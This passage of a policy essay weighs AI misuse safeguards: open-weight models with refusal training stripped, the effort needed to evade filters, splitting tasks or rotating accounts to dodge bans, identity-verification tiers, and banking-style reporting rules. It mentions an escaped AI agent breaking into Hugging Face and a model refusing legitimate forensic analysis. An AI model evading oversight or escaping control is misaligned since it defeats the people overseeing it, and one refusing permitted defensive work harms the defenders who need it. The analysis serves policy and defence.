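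2. Sophisticated users can download an open-weight model instead. They can leave out the filters and cheaply reverse the refusal training with little loss of ability.
3. A downloaded model that seems safe today may become dangerous as people find better ways to modify it.
4. At best, safeguards on hosted models force these attackers to use open-weight models, for which they must supply their own computers and accept slightly worse results.

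He concludes that governments should focus on limiting the damage. For hacking, this means strengthening critical systems such as hospitals, power and water, and the open-source software that much of the internet depends on. For biological and chemical weapons, this means restricting materials and detecting attempts to buy them. He also doubts that banning open-weight models would help, because capable ones are already widely available and criminals would ignore the ban.

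The evidence on open-weight safeguards supports him. Davies said in his talk that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI. Rescorla notes that people already distribute uncensored versions of popular models, so novices may not need to remove safeguards themselves.

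The best reply to Rescorla is the UK AI Security Institute's argument that strong safeguards on the most capable models, though they won't prevent all misuse, can delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. The Institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can prepare. Rescorla's own fourth step implies such a delay, because attackers who have to use open-weight models get results somewhat behind the best. His objection shows that safeguards can't keep an ability from attackers permanently, but a delay of several months could still be valuable, depending on how defenders use it.

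### How long the protection lasts

In the uplift formula, R_none is the risk without one particular assistant, so it should include the harm people can already do with other models, including open-weight ones. In the earlier example, suppose a new open-weight model gives attackers a 3 percent chance of success in 30 days and 8 percent in 100 days. People could then cause 5.5 units of harm a year without the closed assistant. Its safeguards, which used to prevent 5 units a year (7 minus 2), would now prevent only 1.5 (7 minus 5.5), because attackers who find them too much trouble would download the open-weight model instead, and they would prevent none once that model is as capable as the closed one.

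Brown and colleagues found an example of this, in which GPT-5's help made no difference to an attacker who already had a strong open-weight model. Developers should therefore put their strictest safeguards on what their models can do and open-weight models can't. As open-weight models catch up, developers could relax some of the old restrictions, which would block fewer harmless users.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates the time available in cybersecurity. On 16 October 2026, the research group reported that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, hacking abilities that first appear in a closed model in December 2026 will be available in a downloadable model by June or July 2027.

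The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, put the gap at a similar four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so Epoch AI's later figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again. The gap also depends on the skill being tested. GLM-5.3 beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark for finding known software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

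Cost is unlikely to slow attackers much. In the institute's simulated network attack, a full run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for two closed Claude models. Neither open-weight model got as far as the best closed ones, so the low cost of a run doesn't mean the attack would succeed.

### Early access and harder targets

Defenders benefit most from a gap of six or seven months between closed and open-weight models if they start work before the closed model's general release. If its developer gives hospitals' security suppliers and the maintainers of important software access two months early, they have eight or nine months before an equally capable open-weight model appears. Ordinary customers also can't look for ways around the model's safeguards during those first two months. Rescorla mentions that Mozilla used its early access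 to Anthropic's Mythos model to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. He doesn't consider Mozilla typical, because most organisations didn't have early access.

Open-weight developers can also stage their releases, though only until they publish the weights. Axios reported that in August 2026, Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments. By mid-October, Epoch AI was ranking it as an open-weight model. If the weights were public by then, the partners' head start was at most about two months. That is enough time to find many flaws, but probably not enough to repair every hospital system that contains them.

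Finding flaws early doesn't help users until they install the repairs, and publishing a repair can raise their risk of attack in the meantime. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but hadn't yet delivered them to users. An attacker who reads a fix can learn where the flaw is, so the delay between publication and delivery matters as much as the six-to-seven-month gap between models. Software makers could shorten that delay by delivering fixes as soon as they publish them. Hospitals may need money and staff more than access to a new model, because someone still has to test an update and install it on machines that patients depend on.

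Governments can't pay to strengthen everything at once. Rescorla would start with critical systems and widely used open-source software that has no large company behind it, such as Linux and the encryption library OpenSSL. He suggests that governments identify the most important systems, coordinate the work and help fund it. AI could also rewrite old programs in safer programming languages, but he thinks it's unclear whether this would improve security, because people struggle to review so much new code.

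Hardening also fits into Clymer and colleagues' formula. It lowers the damage from each success (D) or the probability that an attempt succeeds, whichever model the attacker uses. In the example with the open-weight model, halving every probability of success would remove 2.75 of the remaining 5.5 units of harm, more than the 1.5 units that the closed assistant's safeguards prevent. These numbers are invented, and hardening thousands of hospitals costs far more than improving one company's filters. But repairs last, even as better open-weight models make safeguards less valuable.

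### Use of these measures in 2026

As of early December 2026, no developer or regulator appears to have made the effort needed to evade safeguards, or response time, a condition for releasing a model or keeping it available. UK AISI comes closest on evasion effort, but it is a government body that tests models in cooperation with companies and doesn't regulate them. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents the rise in evasion time from minutes to hours as a roughly 40-fold improvement in safeguards. That is too generous as a general description, because the figure compares only two models, on biological misuse alone.

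FAR.AI has gone further by turning its tests into a minimum standard. A model meets the standard only if the kinds of publicly known technique used in the tests can't reliably evade its safeguards against misuse for hacking or weapons capable of mass casualties. Timm and colleagues stress that meeting the standard doesn't show a model is secure. The standard is voluntary, and it sets no minimum for the hours or dollars evasion must take and no deadline for repairs.

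Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer could already specify that its safety argument would be undermined if evading a safeguard took less than five hours of expert work. It could also commit to repairing the safeguard or restricting the model within a week.

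## Identity checks and reporting duties borrowed from banking

Evading safeguards is harder when a banned user can't easily open another account, which is one reason to check users' identities. Banks have checked their customers' identities for decades, and US law also punishes people who split up a transaction to avoid the reports banks must file with the government. OpenAI and Anthropic now run similar identity checks on users who want access to their models' most dangerous hacking abilities. Lawmakers could copy the reporting duties too, but these have achieved less in banking than their cost would suggest.

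### How banking law treats split transactions

*Rules for Banks*, in the US government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires banks to have a customer identification programme. A bank typically collects and verifies a new customer's name, address, date of birth and identification number.

A bank must also report any cash transaction of more than $10,000, under eCFR's *Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency*. The report must include the number of the identity document the bank checked. Writing "known customer" instead is not enough, according to the bank examiners' manual, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*.

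Suppose someone with $12,000 in cash tries to avoid a report by depositing $4,000 at each of three branches of a bank on the same day. If the bank knows the deposits are by or for the same person, eCFR's *Aggregation* rule requires it to treat them as one transaction and report the full $12,000.

If the person spreads the deposits over Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, that rule no longer applies, because it adds up only the deposits made in one business day. But the bank may still have to file a suspicious activity report. eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* requires one when the transactions total at least $5,000 and the bank has reason to suspect that they hide criminal money, are designed to evade the reporting rules, or have no apparent lawful purpose. Suspected evasion is enough on its own, so the bank doesn't need to know where the cash came from.

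The person could also go to three different banks, each of which would handle only $4,000 and have no duty to report it. This would still be a crime. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* forbids anyone to structure a transaction with "one or more domestic financial institutions" to evade a report, or to attempt it or help with it. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person breaks another US law at the same time or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

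The offence depends on the person's purpose, not on where the money came from. A restaurant owner who splits $12,000 of honest takings into smaller deposits just to avoid the report could go to prison, while an owner who makes small deposits because business is slow has done nothing wrong.

Congress created the offence in 1986, but the Treasury can adjust the reporting rules around it fairly quickly. It can order businesses in a particular area to report smaller transactions if it has reasonable grounds to think this is necessary to prevent evasion. *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, September 2026) describes one such requirement, under which certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. An AI regulator with a similar power could require extra reports about one capability for a few months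 after a new method of evasion appears.

### A launderer who learns from frozen accounts

Ni, Zheng and Birge (2026), in *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate*, model money laundering as a repeated game between banks, launderers and a regulator. Each round has four steps:

1. Each bank trains a detection program on its own transactions and sends the program's settings, but not the transactions, to a coordinator.
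2. The coordinator combines the programs, and the regulator uses the resulting risk scores to freeze suspicious accounts.
3. Launderers observe the freezes and change their methods.
4. Investigations later reveal which transactions were criminal.

The launderer estimates the regulator's threshold as the lowest risk score among the frozen transactions. The launderer then chooses the next round's transactions, Gₜ₊₁, to maximise

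E[V(Gₜ₊₁)] − P(detected | Gₜ₊₁, Hₜ) · C − c(Gₜ₊₁, Gₜ).

V is the value of the money laundered, Hₜ is the history of freezes, C is the penalty for getting caught and c is the cost of changing from the present pattern. The launderer can send smaller amounts, change the timing, use other intermediaries or replace accounts. Each change is worthwhile only if it lowers the expected penalty by more than it costs, including the value of any laundering given up. The launderer in the model has somewhat more information than a real launderer, who would see which accounts were frozen but not their risk scores.

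The paper compares a fixed threshold with a scheme that rewards banks for early, accurate warnings. Suppose a bank reports a probability ŷₜ that a transaction is criminal, and an investigation settles the matter at time T. With y = 1 for a criminal transaction and y = 0 for a harmless one, the bank's credit for that report is

γᵀ⁻ᵗ · Cₑ · [1 − (ŷₜ − y)²],

where Cₑ is the value at stake and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much credit older reports keep. A bank that recognised the crime early earns this credit over more rounds. On average, a bank earns most by reporting what it really believes. If it thinks the probability is 70 percent, reporting 70 percent earns an average of 0.79 per unit of value, while reporting 56 percent earns 0.77. The scheme has to score harmless transactions as well, because a bank that earned credit only on confirmed crimes would do best to call every customer a criminal.

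The researchers tested both policies on 1.4 million artificial transactions. The simulated launderer could split transactions into α parts and reduce their frequency to a fraction β of the original, incurring a penalty of (α − 1)² + (1 − β)².

| Policy | Parts (α) | Frequency (β) | Cost of adapting | Loss in detection performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 2.3 | 0.65 | 1.81 | 13.7% |
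| Credit for early warnings, γ = 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 3.9% |
| Credit for early warnings, γ = 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 1.2% |

In the paper's simulation, the launderer adapted most against the fixed threshold. According to the paper, a regulator that reliably acts on early signals makes adapting pointless, because it will catch the new pattern early too. But the simulation's costs are invented, and the launderer couldn't open new accounts, whereas AI misusers often do.

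The objective function also suggests that identity checks might shift fraudsters from account rotation to task splitting. Suppose a fraud using a hosted AI model brings in $6,000, and the company has a 50 percent chance of detecting and banning the account. If replacing the account costs the fraudster $100 worth of time, the expected profit is $5,950. Splitting the task would lower the chance of detection to 10 percent but take $1,000 of extra work, reducing the expected profit to $4,990, so the fraudster has no reason to do it. Now suppose identity checks raise the cost of a replacement account to $5,000. The expected profit is then $3,500 without splitting and $4,500 with it. The checks reduce the fraudster's best expected profit by about a quarter, but they also make task splitting worthwhile, so a company that introduces them should expect more of it.

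Freezing an account also ends the chance to learn from it. In another of the paper's simulations, freezing every suspicious transaction immediately prevented 49 percent of losses. Watching some of them for longer prevented 79 percent, though detecting a crime took 2.1 days on average instead of 1.2. An AI company could likewise find more of an attacker's accounts by leaving one open, provided it blocked the most dangerous tool calls.

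### When sharing information backfires

Monitoring can drive away a bank's customers, who dislike delays and wrongly frozen accounts and may move to a less careful competitor. In the model, a depositor's satisfaction falls by α_φ × φ, where φ is how intensively the bank monitors and α_φ is how much customers mind. If W is the overall benefit to society, the paper ranks four arrangements as follows:

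- If customers don't mind monitoring (α_φ = 0): W(no sharing) ≤ W(voluntary sharing) ≤ W(sharing with credits) ≤ W(mandatory full sharing).
- If they do mind and competition is intense enough: W(voluntary sharing) < W(no sharing) < W(sharing with credits) ≤ W(mandatory full sharing).
- If α_φ passes a further threshold: W(mandatory full sharing) < W(sharing with credits).

Voluntary sharing can be worse than none because each bank has a reason to understate its suspicions. The combined program then relies on distorted reports and detects less than each bank would alone, using its own undistorted information, but the banks still pay for the investigations.

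The paper's central proposition shows that voluntary sharing without rewards is worse than no sharing, but it doesn't show this for a mandate, despite what the title and abstract suggest. In the calibrated simulations, a mandate without credits achieved 56 percent of the best possible result, compared with 54 percent for no sharing and 87 percent for sharing with credits. On these figures, the mandate is nearly useless but not harmful. It could become harmful if a regulator forced companies to send reports but couldn't tell whether the reports were honest, since that would closely resemble voluntary sharing without rewards.

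The ranking also depends on the assumption that intense competition makes reports almost uninformative. In the paper's detection test, sharing still helped when banks understated what they reported by 20 percent. Banks that didn't share missed 21.9 percent of criminal transactions, those that understated missed 19.8 percent, and those that shared honestly missed 10.4 percent. Honest sharing also raised the proportion of harmless transactions flagged from 2.8 to 5.7 percent.

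AI companies have similar reasons to understate their suspicions, because a developer known for reporting its customers may lose them. A regulator could reduce penalties for a developer whose early warnings prove accurate. Checking those warnings would be harder than in banking, because investigators often won't find out what a suspicious user meant to do.

### Verified accounts and access tiers

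Banks identify all their customers, whereas the AI programmes described here verify people who want more than the ordinary service allows. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states the principle that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

In August 2026 OpenAI added two access tiers, Blue and Red, to its Daybreak programme for security work, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals must pass an identity check that includes a government document. They also need a paid plan and a physical security key, which holds a login credential that nobody can copy to another device. Existing members had until 1 October to meet the security requirements.

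Under Blue, OpenAI reduces refusals on two of its GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna. Its flagship, Astra, keeps the standard safeguards unless the user has Red access. A specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval, and API customers must connect to it from approved network addresses.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated on 6 October 2026, has three tiers.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | User limit | Target time for a decision |
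|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual applicant shows a physical identity document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Red Team applicants must attest that they run background checks, and a small testing firm without recognised credentials needs a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past year. This evidence helps establish whether a self-described security tester really has a client, which Talos's analysts couldn't determine from the logs. It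 doesn't prove that a later job is genuine, so Anthropic also requires in-house and government teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

Approval doesn't remove every limit. All three tiers forbid extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data, among other things.

Anthropic also restricts what approved companies can pass on to their own customers. A security firm needs separate approval to use the programme for client work. In a managed service, clients may receive only finished results that the firm's staff have reviewed. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. For hacking abilities, these limits reduce the risk of one account hiding many unknown users, as the life-science platform's account did.

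These programmes do little about misuse that ordinary models can support. The person who ran 400 frauds in the earlier example wouldn't need special hacking abilities, so wouldn't have to apply. Full identity checks for every user would cover that person, but also everyone who uses a chatbot for harmless tasks such as writing a birthday speech.

### Reporting suspicions instead of incidents

The AI laws in California and New York require companies to report certain serious incidents. A bank has to report earlier, when it has reason to suspect a customer, even if nobody has been harmed. It normally has 30 days to report after first detecting the suspicious facts, or up to 60 if it hasn't yet identified a suspect. If the scheme is ongoing, it must also phone the authorities immediately.

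AI companies already tell authorities about some cases, as Anthropic did during the 2025 espionage campaign. The US government also takes part in Anthropic's reviews for Specialized Access, which gives it a role before any misuse of that access. A duty modelled on banking would go further by requiring an AI company to report any user it had reason to suspect of splitting up work on a weapon or a major cyberattack. The company could have reason to suspect someone who kept returning after bans and changing methods, even if no single session proved a crime.

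Banks must also keep suspicious activity reports secret from the customer. This matters for adaptive misuse because attackers, as in Ni and colleagues' game, learn from what happens to their accounts. A ban gives an attacker some information about what the company can detect, while a secret report gives none. But a company that keeps serving a user it has reported might be helping with the attack, so it would need clear rules on what to block while the authorities investigate. The 30-day period would also be far too long for a break-in that takes three hours.

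The regulation protects banks from lawsuits over the reports they make. AI companies would probably want the same protection before handing over a customer's conversations. That protection should not cover reports a company knows to be false.

Lawmakers could also copy the structuring offence by making it a crime to split a task in order to evade an AI safeguard, but an offence that broad would be a bad law. A programmer who rephrases a blocked question about killing a child process is trying to get round a filter, and so are researchers who test safeguards. The banking offence also protects a reporting duty set by the state, whereas each AI company writes its own filters and can change them at any time.

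A narrower offence could apply only to people who split their requests to avoid an identity check that the law requires for a dangerous capability. Like the banking offence, it could cover someone who used several companies. Prosecutors could act before an attack. The offence probably wouldn't deter a state-backed group working from abroad, or a criminal who already risks a longer sentence for extortion.

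### Sharing signals between companies

A banned user can move to a competitor, so companies can detect more misuse if they warn each other. US banks can share information under eCFR's *Special Information Sharing Procedures To Deter Money Laundering and Terrorist Activity*, and the rules on suspicious activity let a bank give another institution the underlying facts to prepare a joint report. AI companies sometimes share information too, as when OpenAI warned Anthropic about the propaganda operation in Kenya. A regular exchange could cover technical signs of an attack, such as network addresses or payment details, without including conversations.

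Ni and colleagues' model gives a reason not to expect too much from an exchange that only some companies join. The share of criminal money that moves to routes outside the sharing network is

λ = (p_H − p₀) / (p_H − p₀ + c_route),

where p_H is the chance of detection when both banks on a route share information, p₀ is the chance when neither does, and c_route is the cost of the detour. If sharing raises the chance of detection by 0.4 and the detour costs 0.1 in the same units, 80 percent of the money moves. With a detour cost of 0.4, half of it does. AI misusers can change routes cheaply by opening an account elsewhere or downloading an open-weight model.

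The model also suggests choosing network members by how much business passes between them rather than by size. A small platform that sells access to five companies' AI models might therefore be a more useful member than a large developer that shares few users with the others.

Companies that make DNA to order have a similar problem. They can check who the customer is and compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms, but a buyer could order harmless-looking fragments from several suppliers and join them. The suppliers could detect this by sharing order records, although customers may regard their sequences as trade secrets.

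Splitting a DNA order leaves better evidence than splitting an AI task. A computer can check whether DNA fragments would fit together into a known sequence, and the supplier needs an address to ship them to. Answers from two AI models may share no words and still complete the same plan, and neither company needs to know where the user lives.

### Where AI requests differ from money

Three deposits of $4,000 add up to $12,000, but requests to an AI model can't be added up this way, because one answer may supply the missing part of an attack while 300 others contribute nothing. Counting tokens or tool calls measures usage, so a busy web developer would look more dangerous than an attacker who asks one useful question. Isak and Dressman's inventory of attack components comes closest to a running total. A legal threshold would work better if it applied to specific actions, such as scanning networks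 that the customer doesn't own.

Harmful purpose is also harder to establish than intent to avoid a $10,000 report. A bank can ask a customer for an invoice and compare a payment with the customer's usual business. An AI company often has only the user's word, and the models in Talos's logs repeatedly accepted false claims. OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems that users own, operate or have explicit permission to test, but a filter can't determine from a network address who gave permission. The verification programmes partly solve this by collecting evidence when users apply, before they make any particular request.

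Identity checks fail when an account is stolen, because the person who passed the check is no longer the only one who can use it. Cisco Talos relays a warning from Anthropic about malware that copies saved passwords and browser login cookies from Claude users' computers. A stolen cookie can let a thief into a session the owner has already opened, so a physical security key may not help.

Short-lived credentials limit some of the damage. Organisations with Anthropic's Defense Access must replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 the tier won't allow long-lived keys. With a seven-day limit, the activist who used stolen keys for a month would have had to keep finding new ones.

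A rented account is harder to deal with because its willing owner can pass the identity check, register the security key and then run requests for someone else. Banks face the same problem with money mules, who let criminals use their accounts, but investigators can often follow the money afterwards. Someone who receives only text or code from an account leaves less of a trail.

An AI company also has to be careful about trusting old accounts. In September 2026 the US Treasury was considering whether bank rules should reflect how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). A long record may also reduce false alarms about honest AI users, but thieves would pay more for old accounts if those accounts faced lighter checks.

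### Privacy, exclusion and too many reports

Banking's experience gives critics a strong argument. Ni and colleagues cite estimates that criminals launder between $800 billion and $2 trillion a year, that authorities recover less than 1 percent of it, and that compliance costs about $200 billion. By these estimates, compliance costs at least ten times as much as authorities recover. Supporters can fairly reply that recovered money is a poor measure of success because the rules also deter crime and give investigators evidence. But deterrence is hard to measure, and a new duty for AI companies should not assume it.

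Keeping records is more intrusive for AI than for banking. A bank must keep its suspicious activity reports and supporting documents for five years, but these mostly concern payments rather than private conversations. Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in its verification programme, except organisations that already have an exemption for its most capable models. OpenAI requires a feature called Private Safety Processing for projects that use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention.

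Supporters argue that these programmes are voluntary and that a company can't detect misuse across many sessions without keeping records. These arguments justify keeping some data about people who want access to dangerous capabilities, but they are much weaker as a case for keeping everyone's conversations for five years.

The identity documents themselves are another risk. Anthropic stores users' IDs and selfies with Persona, an identity-checking company, instead of on its own systems, and its contracts restrict how its partners may use the data. This prevents one break-in from exposing both the documents and the conversations, but users have to trust an additional company.

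Some honest people can't pass these checks. Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies, digital IDs or temporary paper IDs, which could exclude a refugee or someone whose passport is being renewed. OpenAI's Daybreak isn't available in every region and excludes anyone under 18. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers the legal environment where an applicant operates, including the risk that someone could compel access, so a capable researcher could be denied access because of the country they work in. It also says the company is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

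The checks also produce errors. OpenAI has admitted that a technical error in its verification process led it to remove access from some Blue users, who had to reapply. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a support reply said that the programme offered no retries or appeals and that staff couldn't override a decision. OpenAI's current instructions allow another attempt in some cases, but support still can't overturn a refusal or explain the checks behind it.

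Supporters can point out that people who fail verification can still use the ordinary models. Anthropic lets applicants reapply after seven days, and gives those who qualify for a lower tier access to that tier while it reviews the rest of their application. A law that made verification compulsory should go further and require providers to explain rejections, let people appeal to a human, and accept alternatives from those without standard documents, such as confirmation from a university or employer.

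A duty to report suspicions could also produce too many reports. The banking rule protects a bank that reports an innocent customer but may penalise one that fails to report a guilty customer, so reporting is often the safer choice. Most AI misuse is rare enough that even an accurate monitor would flag mainly innocent people. But competition encourages companies to disclose as little as possible, so they could send many reports with little useful information. The Treasury is considering higher reporting thresholds for banks, and an AI law could similarly limit its duty to a few severe harms, as well as require a human to review each report before the company sends it.

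Antitrust law makes sharing information harder because AI companies are competitors. Exchanging technical signs of an attack carries less legal risk than agreeing on which customers to refuse, which could look like a group boycott. Such an agreement could also cut off a wrongly accused user from every major model at once. Each company should therefore make its own decision based on the shared facts and give the user a way to correct them. Supporters of wider sharing could ask for a narrow legal exemption for security information that would not cover prices, product plans or release dates.

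### When safeguards slow down defenders

Defenders often need help with the same material that attackers produce. In July 2026, when Hugging Face was investigating the break-in by OpenAI's escaped agent, its main cloud-based AI model refused to analyse forensic data. Talos reports that this refusal delayed the response, and calls such delays a "safety penalty". It argues that safeguards slow defenders who use commercial models, while attackers can choose models without safeguards.

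A model that screens requests by their content may refuse to explain evidence from a break-in, because the evidence contains the attacker's commands and tools and the request can look like one for help with an attack.

Cisco Talos advises security teams to measure how often models refuse their work and to consider running their own models. One option is to send refused requests to an unrestricted local model. This would have helped in an emergency like Hugging Face's, but the local model needs protection because an intruder who reached it could use it without restrictions. Cisco sells equipment for private computing systems, so it has a commercial interest in this advice.

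Supporters of safeguards can reply that removing them for everyone would also help malware authors, who would like to know how a defender might analyse their code. Verified access is meant to separate defenders from malware authors. Anthropic's Defense Access explicitly covers incident response and malware analysis, and the company has brought its Claude Mythos 5 model into its security product, as described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The announcement also includes a $35 million fund for securing open-source software.

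Approved access works best for organisations that apply before they need it. A two-day wait is reasonable for a planned project but too long during a break-in. Both companies also warn that approved users may still meet refusals or blocks. A developer could offer emergency access to organisations it has already identified, letting them analyse evidence immediately but not attack outside systems. It could review the session afterwards, when a delay would no longer help the intruder.
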